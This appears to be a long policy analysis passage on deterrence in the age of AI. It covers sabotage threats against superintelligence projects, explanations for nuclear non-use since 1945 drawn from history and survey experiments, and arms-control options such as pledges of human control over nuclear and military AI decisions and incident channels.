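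Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, sees serious obstacles to deterring the development of a future superintelligence. A state cannot easily make a clear threat about a technology it cannot yet describe, and it may have no reliable way to tell that a rival is close. Progress is likely to be gradual, so there may be no obvious moment when a country crosses the threshold. Even a country that developed such a system might be slow to use it effectively for military purposes.

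In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) of the Center for AI Safety replied to earlier critics that deterrence does not need a precise red line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has shut down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja think governments could begin with a vague line and make it clearer through regular talks.

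Everyone would notice if the power grid failed. A company, however, could hand its research over to AI without any visible change to its building, and its own staff might disagree about whether a recursion had begun. Talks could settle what the line meant, but an outside government would still need inspectors or spies to find out whether anyone had crossed it.

Sabotage is also hard to time. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that a recursion could take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years. But Pimpale points out that sabotage would work only if it came early, because the leader will already have trained its most capable systems by the time its lead is large enough. The leader could also copy those systems to other data centres. A government may therefore act too late if it waits for clear evidence,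 or attack a project that was no threat if it acts on early signs.

### Attribution and punishment

A state that relies on retaliation has to know who attacked it. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue that MAIM would fail partly because sabotage is hard to trace. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, since its purpose is to stop a dangerous project before it succeeds. A developer that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back even if it would never learn who did it.

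This answers that objection well but creates another difficulty. Large training runs can fail for ordinary reasons, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues think saboteurs could easily hide their work. A developer that mistook sabotage for a fault would just start again, without learning that it had crossed another country's red line. It might also blame sabotage for an ordinary fault and retaliate against a country that had done nothing. A government that wants its attack to serve as a warning has to make it noticeable, but the target will then try to block the attacker's access.

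Another group of critics, led by Iskander Rehman of RAND, doubted that the punishment would be severe enough. A country that gives up its AI project loses the project. A country that carries on and suffers sabotage also loses the project, so it might as well try. In Tan's model, if each side's project has a probability m of being sabotaged successfully, the threshold for racing becomes

I / ((1 − m)π)

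When I is 10 and π is 0.9, a 50 per cent chance of sabotage raises the threshold only from 11 to 22, while a 90 per cent chance raises it to 111. Sabotage would therefore have to be very reliable to deter a state that badly wanted the prize. Nuclear retaliation can deter even when it is much less certain, because the attacker would lose far more from it than from carrying out the attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some states might race anyway. They argue that the threat would still be useful, because it would make the developer spend money on protection and could push it towards less risky methods. Rivals would also learn something about the developer's intentions if it refused all inspections and kept fortifying its data centres. These are reasonable claims about slowing a race, but they are more modest than the claim that no state would dare to start one.

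MAIM also has to influence companies. Lonergan notes that the firms developing AI may have different interests from their governments, so a threat that worried the Chinese or American leadership might not change a company's plans. She is more hopeful about deterring particular uses of military AI than its development. She also thinks credible threats to power supplies, data centres and access to advanced chips might have some influence on a rival.

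Carrying out such a threat against a nuclear-armed state could be very dangerous. Generous and colleagues ask how far an attack on AI infrastructure would escalate a conflict, and whether AI companies and scientists would be legal targets in a war if armed forces relied on their work. The answers may depend on what else a data centre is used for. If it trains new models but also helps process military intelligence, an attack meant to slow AI research could make it harder for the state to see what its enemy was doing. The state might then suspect that a larger attack was coming, as it might if it lost a satellite used for both conventional operations and nuclear warning.

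## What has kept nuclear weapons from being used since 1945?

The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and another on Nagasaki three days later. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since, although nuclear-armed states have fought many wars and lost several of them. Scholars mostly attribute this non-use to leaders' fear of retaliation, their belief that the weapons are too abhorrent to use, their concern for their country's reputation, or luck.

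All four explanations could be partly true. They lead to different expectations about a war against a country without nuclear weapons, so such wars are the most useful for telling them apart.

| Explanation | What holds a leader back | What to expect if the enemy has no nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of retaliation | The nuclear weapons of the enemy or its allies | Nuclear use if it would help to win |
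| Nuclear taboo | A belief that use is wrong, or fear of people who believe it | Restraint, even at a high military cost |
| Tradition of non-use | Damage to the user's reputation | Restraint, unless the stakes are high enough |
| Luck | Nothing reliable | Some close calls that ended well by chance |

### Fear of retaliation

No two nuclear-armed states have fought a full-scale war with each other. The Soviet Union and China fought on their border in 1969, and India and Pakistan fought in Kashmir in 1999, but both conflicts stayed small. By contrast, the great powers fought two world wars between 1914 and 1945. The United States, the only country to have used nuclear weapons in war, did so when no other country had them.

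*Nuclear Shibboleths* (Goddard and Larkin, 2025) separates the damage retaliation would do from its credibility, whereas many scholars treat fear of retaliation as a single cause. The distinction matters for "precision" nuclear weapons, which combine low yields with accurate guidance. A rival may find it easier to believe that a government would use them, but they would do less damage. Suppose they cut the damage from retaliation from 1,000 units to 50 and raise its probability from 1 to 30 per cent. The expected damage rises from 10 to 15, which strengthens deterrence. If the probability rises only to 10 per cent, the expected damage falls to 5, which weakens it.

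Fear of retaliation is a weaker explanation for restraint towards countries without nuclear weapons. The Strategist's *Hiroshima, Nagasaki and seventy years of nuclear non-use* points out that nuclear-armed states have not used nuclear weapons against them since 1945 either. Britain did not do so in the Falklands War of 1982, nor did the Soviet Union during its long war in Afghanistan. Some countries without nuclear weapons seem to have counted on this restraint. Argentina invaded British territory, and Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, when Israel probably already had nuclear weapons.

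Defenders of the theory reply that the victim's allies might retaliate, or that using nuclear weapons once would make other countries readier to use them later. But a leader who holds back to avoid setting a precedent is not responding to a particular enemy's weapons, which makes this explanation hard to distinguish from one based on reputation.

### The nuclear taboo and the tradition of non-use

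In *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999), Nina Tannenwald called deterrence "either wrong or incomplete" as an explanation for non-use. She accepted that luck had played a part, but argued that revulsion at the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had grown into a moral norm against using nuclear weapons. Leaders may come to share that revulsion and find nuclear use unthinkable, or they may only expect the public to condemn it.

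The norm against using nuclear weapons formed gradually, as people came to see them as different in kind from other weapons. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *What Is the Nuclear Taboo and Is Putin About to Break It?*, weak safeguards in the early years might have let military leaders use nuclear weapons without a presidential order. President Eisenhower also authorised commanders to use them in emergencies if they could not reach him.

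In *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), T. V. Paul proposes that a tradition, which is weaker than a taboo, restrains leaders. In his account, they know that nuclear use would be catastrophic for people and the environment, and expect it to ruin the user's reputation. Each year of restraint strengthens the tradition and makes breaking it more damaging. Paul considers "taboo" too strong a word because a taboo should forbid even discussing the act, whereas nuclear-armed states have plans for using their weapons and leaders have considered it in several crises.

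A tradition of non-use is more fragile than a taboo in one respect. The Stimson Center notes that one nuclear attack would end the tradition. A taboo could survive an attack, just as murder remains taboo even though people commit it.

The main difficulty for both explanations is that moral feeling and self-interest often lead to the same choice. Tannenwald acknowledged that a rationalist could accept the taboo as a sensible convention about weapons that are uniquely destructive and impossible to defend against. Historical documents may not show which motive mattered more, because an official who finds the weapons abhorrent may still argue against using them in military terms to persuade colleagues.

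### Korea and Vietnam

In 1950 the United States had about 300 atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had perhaps five. China and North Korea had none. When Chinese troops drove back the American-led forces in Korea that November, President Truman told reporters that use of the bomb had always been under active consideration. The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington in alarm. In *Containing the Atom*, Pauly (2010) argues that officials such as Paul Nitze, then at the State Department, could threaten nuclear retaliation and still set a very high barrier to nuclear use, and that this position helped create the tradition of not using nuclear weapons.

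The Eisenhower administration seriously considered using atomic weapons to end the Korean War in 1953. Many officials thought the bombs could stop the Chinese, but Tannenwald argues that Eisenhower held back because of the reaction he expected at home and abroad. Eisenhower himself does not seem to have found using the weapons unthinkable. In March 1953 he and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would somehow have to be destroyed. The norm therefore restrained him mostly because other people believed in it, which is close to Paul's account.

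Fear of retaliation may have helped keep the United States from using nuclear weapons in the Korean War. American planners worried that the Soviet Union might respond by bombing ports in South Korea or Japan. They also wanted to save atomic bombs for a possible war in Europe, and there were few large targets left in Korea. The armistice in July 1953 came before Eisenhower had to choose between using the bomb and fighting a longer war.

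Nuclear restraint in the Vietnam War is harder to explain by deterrence, because the United States lost to a country without nuclear weapons. In 1968 General William Westmoreland began planning for possible nuclear use near the besieged base at Khe Sanh, and President Johnson stopped him. In 1972 President Nixon suggested using a nuclear bomb, and Kissinger told him it would be too much. Nixon's suggestion is evidence against a taboo so strong that leaders cannot consider breaking it, but the decision not to use nuclear weapons is consistent with either a weaker taboo or a tradition of non-use.

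Nuclear weapons might not have won the Vietnam War. Four scientists studied the question for the Pentagon in 1966 and concluded that the weapons would be of little use against small groups of soldiers moving through forests. American troops were concentrated in large bases and ports, so they would have been much better targets if the Soviet Union or China had given nuclear weapons to the other side. Some of the restraint that scholars credit to morality may therefore have been military judgement.

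### What the public would support

Researchers have used survey experiments to separate these motives. They give similar groups of people different versions of a crisis, so any large difference in the answers must come from what changed between the versions.

In "Atomic Aversion" (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans whether they would prefer a nuclear or a conventional strike to destroy an al-Qaeda nuclear laboratory in Syria. When both had a 90 per cent chance of success, only about 19 per cent preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike's chance fell to 45 per cent, about half did. The researchers concluded that norms were a weak constraint, and that people who opposed nuclear use mainly feared setting a precedent that could lead to nuclear attacks on the United States.

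Sagan and Valentino (2017) asked Americans to imagine a ground war in Iran that would kill another 20,000 American soldiers unless the United States dropped a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. Nearly 60 per cent said they would approve of the bombing, even if it killed two million civilians.

Other researchers found that this support was easy to reduce. It fell when Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reminded people of the ethical and legal rules against attacking civilians, and when Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells gave them vivid descriptions of what a nuclear explosion does. In surveys, Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino found less support for nuclear use in Britain than in the United States, France or Israel. Peace Research Center Prague's *New Publication* summarises an experiment in which Russian public support for nuclear use against NATO countries remained stable after the invasion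 of Ukraine, despite the Russian government's threats.

Public support for a nuclear attack also depends on the alternatives. In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) asked 1,046 Americans in January 2023 about attacks on a Chinese or Russian weapons factory during a war with Japan. Each person compared ten pairs of attacks, which varied at random in the weapon, the target country, the scale of the casualties and the chance of success (65 or 95 per cent). Cyberattacks were the most popular, followed by conventional weapons, cluster munitions, chemical weapons, biological weapons and nuclear weapons. People chose a nuclear attack over the alternative only 32.7 per cent of the time. Even when the nuclear attack was more likely to succeed, 76 per cent chose the other weapon.

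The ranking held when casualties and success were equal, which supports the idea that people object to nuclear weapons as such. But fear of retaliation may explain part of the ranking, because China and Russia could both respond with nuclear weapons, and people may have expected a nuclear attack to provoke them more than a cyberattack would. The gap between nuclear and chemical weapons was also small, so the aversion is not unique to nuclear weapons.

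### What officials and politicians would support

The public does not decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Logan (2025) argues in *Elite-Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons* that non-use may depend on the restraint of elites, because public support for nuclear use is so high and changeable. A survey in *Elite-public gaps in support for nuclear and chemical strikes* (Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf, 2024) found that British MPs and citizens held substantially different views.

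In *Atomic responsiveness* (2025), Smetana, Sukin and colleagues tested whether public opinion influences such elites. They surveyed 103 British MPs and 826 government employees in policy roles, 406 of them British and 420 American. In one scenario, Iran ignored a public warning of nuclear retaliation and attacked American or British bases with nerve gas, killing 4,700 troops and 6,100 local civilians. The president or prime minister could respond with nuclear missiles, which had a high chance of destroying Iran's chemical weapons, or with conventional missiles, which had a moderate chance. Some respondents read that 81 per cent of the public supported a nuclear response, and others read that 81 per cent opposed it.

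| | Would advise nuclear use: public opposed | Would advise nuclear use: public in favour | Expected their leader to prefer it: public opposed | Expected their leader to prefer it: public in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government employees | 34% | 57% | 48% | 67% |
| UK government employees | 26% | 42% | 37% | 59% |
| British MPs | 19% | 35% | 23% | 36% |

Over a third of the American employees would have advised a nuclear attack on a country without nuclear weapons, even if the public overwhelmingly opposed it. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that nuclear use is unthinkable. The effect of public opinion is consistent with restraint based partly on concern for reputation, but it shows that the public can push leaders towards nuclear use as well as hold them back.

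The result for MPs is less certain because, with only about 50 in each group, the 16-point difference is roughly consistent with any effect from zero to 33 points. The government employees came from an online survey platform, and few of them are likely to ever advise a leader on nuclear weapons.

In a scenario where North Korea had already used nuclear weapons against American or British forces, support for nuclear use was higher and public opinion mattered less. The poll had a clear effect only on the British employees. This suggests that one nuclear attack could remove some of the restraint on using nuclear weapons again.

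### Cuba and the argument from luck

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy blockaded the island, and after 13 days the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. In return, Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

The Cuban missile crisis is good evidence that fear of retaliation restrained both leaders. The United States had about four times as many intercontinental missiles, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Luck in war*, yet Kennedy chose a compromise over an attack. We would expect this from Jervis's argument about nuclear superiority.

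But the leaders did not control everything that could have started a war. Kennedy's military advisers, who wanted to invade Cuba, did not know that Soviet troops there had dozens of short-range nuclear weapons. Soviet officers shot down an American spy plane without permission from Moscow. American sailors, unaware that the Soviet submarine B-59 carried a nuclear torpedo, dropped practice depth charges to force it to the surface. By some accounts the submarine's captain wanted to fire the torpedo and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it.

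Harold Trinkunas and Herbert Lin describe another incident in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*. An intruding bear at a base near Duluth, Minnesota, set off alarms at other bases in the region. At Volk airfield in Wisconsin, the wrong alarm sounded, signalling that war had begun. An officer realised the mistake before nuclear-armed fighters took off.

Weiner (2023) contrasts two readings of such incidents. The usual one is that deterrence "fails safe" because cool heads, technical safeguards and a general reluctance to launch prevent disaster. The other, which Weiner credits to the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas, is that the good outcomes were luck, meaning that the weapons stayed unused for reasons that nobody's policy or control can explain. Pelopidas (2017) warns in *The unbearable lightness of luck* that overconfidence in our ability to control nuclear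 weapons is itself dangerous.

The two readings can be hard to tell apart because the outcome is usually the same. Suppose a false alarm has to get past four independent checks, each of which misses it one time in ten. It would lead to a launch once in 10,000 times. If only one check were left, the alarm would still end safely nine times out of ten. Historians therefore need to know what would have happened if the person who stopped the error had not stopped it, in order to judge how lucky the world was.

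At Volk, the aircraft would have taken off to intercept Soviet bombers, not to attack the Soviet Union, so other people would have had time to correct the mistake. Others might also have had time to correct Petrov's false alarm in 1983. If the B-59's captain was about to fire, far less could have prevented a nuclear explosion. The submarine is therefore the strongest of these examples for the luck argument, but the account of what happened aboard depends on disputed memories.

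Luck better explains why nuclear weapons have not been used by accident since 1945 than why they have not been used deliberately. American presidents chose for years not to use them in Vietnam, and luck cannot account for those decisions.

### How much do 81 years prove?

Suppose that each year has the same, independent probability p of nuclear use in war. The chance of 81 years without it is

(1 − p)^81

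If the risk of nuclear use had been constant at about 3.6 per cent a year, the chance of no use since 1945 would have been 5 per cent. We can therefore rule out a constant risk above that level with 95 per cent confidence, but we can't rule out lower ones. What we should expect next depends heavily on whether the true risk is near zero or near this limit.

| Constant annual risk | Chance of 81 years without use | Chance of use in the next 10 years |
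|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 1% |
| 1% | 44% | 10% |
| 2% | 19% | 18% |
| 3.6% | 5% | 31% |

Eight decades without nuclear use are only weak evidence that the annual risk is low. The chance of going that long without use is about 92 per cent if the annual risk is 0.1 per cent, and about 44 per cent if it is 1 per cent. Someone who began by thinking these two risks equally likely should therefore now be only about 68 per cent confident in the lower one (0.92/(0.92 + 0.44)).

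The risk has not been constant. If all the danger had come from five crises, the same method would put the upper limit on the risk at 45 per cent per crisis. The record also cannot show why nobody used a nuclear weapon, since all four explanations are consistent with 81 years of non-use. Analysts therefore have to study individual decisions, even though they often lack the most important documents.

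### Ukraine in the autumn of 2022

By September 2022 Russian troops were retreating in north-eastern Ukraine, and others near the southern city of Kherson were at risk of being cut off. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, American intelligence agencies put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon at 50 per cent if its army in Kherson faced collapse. In November Russia withdrew from the city without using one.

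Russia had less reason to fear nuclear retaliation in Ukraine than it would in a war with NATO, because Ukraine had no nuclear weapons and no ally obliged to defend it. But the United States warned of catastrophic consequences if Russia used nuclear weapons, and Russia might have feared a large conventional attack on its forces. Russia also risked its reputation with China and India, which it depended on to buy its oil, and President Xi publicly opposed nuclear threats in November 2022. A nuclear weapon might also have done little to stop Ukrainian troops, who were spread over a long front.

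Any of these reasons might have been enough, or Putin may never have been close to ordering an attack. The lack of an attack does not show that the American estimate was wrong, because an event with a 50 per cent chance fails to happen half the time.

The crisis gives clearer evidence of what nuclear threats do. Trinkunas and Lin, drawing on work by Janice Stein, suggest that Putin's threats slowed American deliveries of advanced weapons but also encouraged Ukraine to build its own cruise missiles and heavy drones, which Washington could not hold back.

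### India and Pakistan in May 2025

India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India attacked Pakistani bases that probably have nuclear roles, a rare case of one nuclear-armed state bombing another's nuclear-related sites. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) cites these attacks when warning that AI-guided attacks on such sites could provoke nuclear retaliation. On the last day of fighting, Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the body that controls the country's nuclear weapons, but the defence minister then denied that one was planned. A ceasefire followed within hours.

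The taboo is probably not the main reason that neither India nor Pakistan used nuclear weapons. Before the fighting, Tannenwald had argued that the taboo was weak in Pakistan, where many people see nuclear weapons as the ultimate defence against India. CNDP's *Does the Nuclear Taboo Constrain India and Pakistan?* summarises this argument and her concern that India was drifting away from its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

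Fear of retaliation fits the case better, since each side could have destroyed the other's cities. The fighting also ended long before Pakistan faced the kind of defeat its nuclear weapons are meant to prevent. India did not send a large army across the border, so the conflict did not show how Pakistan would respond to one advancing on Lahore.

### Are leaders rational enough to be deterred?

McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, questions the assumption that leaders will weigh costs and benefits sensibly. Rose McDermott, a political psychologist, identifies four common biases that could affect nuclear decisions:

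- **Overconfidence** is being more certain than accurate. In simulated wars, overconfident players were more likely to attack.
- **The planning fallacy** is expecting a project to be quicker, cheaper and more successful than similar projects have been. Putin expected to win in Ukraine within days.
- **The illusion of validity** is trusting a prediction because it makes a good story. In one study, people thought nuclear war after a clash between NATO and the Soviet Union was more likely than nuclear war from any cause, which is impossible.
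- **The prominence effect** is letting one value, such as national security, override all others when justifying a decision, however much harm the decision does.

McDermott is most worried about personalist leaders, who don't share power with institutions. They often choose advisers for loyalty, so nobody corrects their mistakes. A leader with a terminal illness might not care about surviving a war, and one seeking revenge might retaliate before thinking about the consequences. Time pressure makes all of these risks worse.

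Deterrence does not require perfect reasoning, however. Suppose a state would gain 10 by attacking but lose 100 if the other side retaliated, so that attacking makes sense only if the chance of retaliation is below 10 per cent. An overconfident leader who thinks the chance is 40 per cent when it is really 80 will still hold back. Nuclear weapons leave a large margin for error as long as retaliation is likely. The margin shrinks if a leader has real reason to think that retaliation might fail, because modest overconfidence could then be enough to make attacking seem worthwhile.

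The desire for revenge may strengthen deterrence. A purely rational government might see no point in retaliating after losing its cities, but an attacker cannot rely on its victim to reason that way. Revenge is more dangerous after a false alarm or a limited attack, when holding back could still save millions of lives.

Most of McDermott's evidence comes from experiments on ordinary decisions and from examples of leaders' behaviour in conventional wars. Stalin, Mao and Kim Jong Un have all had enormous personal power and nuclear weapons, and none has used the weapons. That is some evidence that even such leaders can be deterred, but three cases are too few to conclude that the next such leader will be.

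### What AI and cyber weapons would have to change

AI or cyber weapons could weaken a leader's fear of retaliation without actually working, but the leader would have to believe that they had left the enemy unable to strike back. The wargame in which only teams with a cyber exploit used nuclear weapons is direct, if artificial, evidence for this. We can only infer that real leaders would trust such an exploit as readily as the players did.

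The taboo on using nuclear weapons does not extend to disabling them. Americans in Allison and colleagues' survey preferred cyberattacks to every other weapon, so a leader might face little moral opposition to a cyberattack on an enemy's nuclear command. Trinkunas and Lin add that an attacker might expect the victim to hesitate to answer a non-nuclear attack with nuclear weapons. The attacker could therefore make nuclear war more likely without breaking the taboo. Nobody has tested whether people would still approve of the cyberattack if they knew about that danger.

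AI could also weaken the taboo by making nuclear attacks seem less indiscriminate. Goddard and Larkin argue that precise low-yield weapons could make nuclear use more acceptable if people object mainly to civilian deaths. Precision should make little difference if they object to nuclear weapons as such. The surveys suggest that both objections matter. They don't show that AI could improve targeting enough to change anyone's mind, and it might not, since even a small nuclear explosion can spread radiation.

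Concern for its reputation would restrain a government less if it could escape blame for using nuclear weapons. Hiding a missile launch from satellites is very difficult, but a government might use faked videos to claim that the enemy had fired first. It might also use AI to fake public support. In the Iran scenario, one opinion poll raised the share of people who would advise nuclear use by 16 to 23 percentage points. The participants had no reason to doubt the poll, so the experiment does not show that a fake one would fool real advisers with better information.

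If luck is a large part of why nuclear weapons have not been used since 1945, the risk depends largely on how often dangerous incidents happen and how often someone stops them. Suppose there are 50 serious incidents in a period and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of leading to nuclear use, which makes the total risk about 5 per cent. If cyber intrusions doubled the number of incidents, and greater time pressure made each one twice as likely to lead to nuclear use, the risk would rise to about 18 per cent. If AI instead helped officers recognise half of the errors they would otherwise have missed, and the number of incidents stayed the same, the risk would fall to about 2.5 per cent. These figures are invented, because nobody outside the governments concerned knows how many incidents there have been, and even the governments may not know how close each one came to nuclear use.

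## What can rivals agree on when they cannot count each other's capabilities?

Arms control can limit what states own or what they do. New START limited what Washington and Moscow owned, and it relied on inspectors who could count warheads. A rule of conduct, such as a ban on using poison gas, does not require counting weapons, but each side must be able to detect violations by the other.

Since nobody has a good way to count AI or cyber capabilities, most proposals for restraining them are rules of conduct. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre use past agreements to argue that such rules work best when they are simple and do not depend on guesses about how a technology will develop. Before the First World War, European states banned projectiles that spread poison gas. Germany then released chlorine from canisters at Ypres, which the wording technically allowed.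 A later ban on blinding lasers avoided this problem by covering any laser designed to blind people permanently, whatever its power, and it has held so far.

Governments could write a rule for AI in the same way, forbidding a particular use, such as ordering a nuclear launch, without defining how advanced the software has to be. But an army would probably not notice if a rival changed its launch software, whereas it would notice if lasers blinded its soldiers.

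### Pledges of human control

The United States, Britain and France made the most detailed pledge in a 2022 paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), promising to keep people in control of all actions "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi met in Lima and affirmed, in the White House's words, "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) reports that an official Chinese summary echoed this.

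Presidents Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. He added that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump mentioned "joint guardrails". The Chinese state news agency reported that Xi had urged the two countries to keep AI under human control, which is less than announcing a deal.

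| Pledge | Countries | Form | What people must control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | United States, Britain, France | Joint paper | Everything critical to informing and carrying out a decision on nuclear use |
| November 2024 | United States, China | Each government's account of the meeting | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| November 2026 | United States, China | Spoken | "Major military actions" |

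The 2026 understanding is the broadest, because it covers conventional war, but it is also the vaguest. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would work or who would monitor it.

Russia has made no such pledge. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) found that Russia, India, Israel and North Korea had not expressed a clear official position on AI and nuclear weapons. In December 2024, Russia and North Korea cast the only votes against a UN General Assembly resolution on military AI. A year later, the Assembly voted by a wide margin for a resolution on the risks of using AI in nuclear command and control. Russia and the United States both voted against it. The American vote suggests that a government can support human control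 without wanting other countries to define it.

Putin joined Trump and Xi in a declaration in Shenzhen that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. City News Service's summary, *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*, does not list AI among the subjects. Russia may prefer to leave its position unclear, because a precise pledge would raise questions about Perimeter, the Soviet-era system for retaliating if the leadership is dead.

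### What "human control" leaves open

Suppose an AI system sorts radar data, concludes that an attack is under way and gives a president three options, and the president picks one. This satisfies the 2024 pledge because a person made the decision. If nobody examined the system's conclusion, though, the process might break the 2022 pledge, which also covers actions that inform the decision. But Su and colleagues note that no state has fully explained which actions must stay under human control.

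The amount of control is also unclear. A machine with a human "in the loop" waits for a person's approval before it acts, while one with a human "on the loop" acts unless a person stops it. Either could count as human control, but if an officer loses contact with the system for ten minutes, the first machine does nothing and the second goes ahead.

Diplomats have discussed these questions in more detail for conventional weapons that choose their own targets. A 2024 UN report on those discussions lists what a human operator should be able to do, including exercising judgement, changing the mission, and interrupting or switching off the weapon. The operator also needs enough information about the weapon and its surroundings. A similar standard for nuclear forces would have to specify how much time a leader needs and whether anyone must check the machine's analysis. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist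 at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations if governments do not define which decisions belong to people.

A pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear launches also permits some very dangerous arrangements. For example, a leader could let 20 field commanders launch on their own authority without breaking the pledge, because humans would still make the decision.

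Another country could not check whether a state was keeping its pledge to leave a human in control. Inspectors might see an officer at a console, but engineers could change the software the next day to bypass the officer. To rule this out, inspectors would have to examine the code and return often, and they would learn how to disrupt the system. Even an unaltered system might defeat the pledge's purpose if the officer approves whatever the computer recommends.

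In a September 2026 editorial, Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association called the "human in the loop" principle necessary but insufficient. He proposed a formal commitment by the major nuclear powers and technical talks on "firebreaks", automatic barriers in command systems that would stop AI from taking actions that lead to nuclear escalation. A state could build firebreaks for its own safety whether or not its rivals did, but the rivals would have the same difficulty checking them as checking the pledge.

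### Promises about nuclear command networks

Nuclear-armed states could promise not to carry out cyber operations against one another's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), including warning systems, command posts and launch links. A government that found a fault in one of these systems during a crisis would then have somewhat less reason to suspect an attack.

Governments have strong reasons to refuse a complete ban on intrusions into each other's NC3, because spying on these systems can show whether a rival is preparing to launch. A narrower promise might allow spying and forbid sabotage, but the victim often cannot tell which one an intruder intends. Cheating would also be easy, because a state that had already hidden malware in a rival's network could sign the agreement and leave the malware in place.

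The two sides would also have to agree on what NC3 means. According to Su and colleagues, the Chinese term refers mainly to software and applications for technical command systems, while the American definition also includes the infrastructure for monitoring threats, planning, and directing forces. Each government could publish a list of protected systems, but that would give its rival a list of targets if the agreement broke down. A government might also list ordinary military satellites to protect them in a conventional war.

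Countries without nuclear weapons can attack NC3 too. Ukrainian drones damaged Russian early-warning radars in 2024 and 2025, and an agreement between the United States and Russia would not have bound Ukraine. Su and colleagues think Japan might want the ability to disrupt a rival's nuclear command if it lost confidence in American protection.

A state could reduce the danger by separating its nuclear and conventional networks, and it could begin alone, without relying on the enemy's promises. If its nuclear forces had their own satellites and communications links, an attacker could disable the conventional ones without seeming to prepare a nuclear strike. But a rival would hesitate to rely on the separation, because it could count the satellites but not see where all their data goes. The owner could secretly use a "nuclear" satellite to guide conventional missiles.

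Separation is expensive, and the United States has instead combined data from many shared sensors. Some officials may also hope that an enemy would spare a shared satellite for fear of nuclear war. A separate network with only a few hubs is a tempting target for a deliberate attack, so separation makes most sense if the nuclear network also has several independent routes.

### From incidents at sea to incidents with AI

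In the 1960s American and Soviet warships and aircraft often harassed one another, and ships sometimes collided. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972. It required captains to keep clear of each other's ships, forbade them to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships, and provided signals for announcing dangerous manoeuvres. Officers from the two navies met every year to discuss complaints. The agreement did not limit the number of ships, and it needed no inspectors, because a captain could see whether another ship had come too close.

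Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre have suggested a similar agreement for autonomous systems. Uncrewed boats and aircraft might have to show that no one is aboard, keep a minimum distance from crewed vessels and follow set procedures if they lose contact with their operators. States could also agree to warn each other when one of their drones malfunctions.

States might refuse because predictable drones are easier to exploit. If a navy announced that its drones would turn away from any ship within 500 metres, a rival could use fishing boats to herd them out of an area. A drone that signals it has no crew may also be a more tempting target. China seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea in 2016 and returned it a few days later. A government could also harass a rival deliberately and blame the software. But the rival would see what the drone did, whatever the reason, and could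 complain or respond if it kept happening.

The same rules would do less to protect missile submarines. Two governments might agree not to follow each other's submarines with drones, but a country might have to reveal where its submarine had been in order to complain about a violation.

In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Bessent later said that each side would be able to alert the other directly to serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he also expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November,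 but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Suppose American officials find a Chinese AI agent in a military network and think there is an even chance that it got there by accident. Beijing then sends a message saying that it was an accident. If China would send that message after 90 per cent of real accidents but only 30 per cent of deliberate intrusions, the chance of an accident rises to

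0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75 per cent

If China would always claim that a deliberate intrusion was an accident, Washington would learn nothing useful from the claim. A channel for reporting accidents would be more valuable if the sender also gave details the other side could check, such as when the accident happened and how to shut the AI agent down. But those details might reveal how the agent worked, and a government embarrassed by losing control of it might prefer to say nothing.

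The channel also has to stay open when relations are bad. China and the United States met to discuss nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China chose not to continue the talks, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). An AI incident would be most dangerous during a crisis over Taiwan.

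### The trade-off between transparency and security

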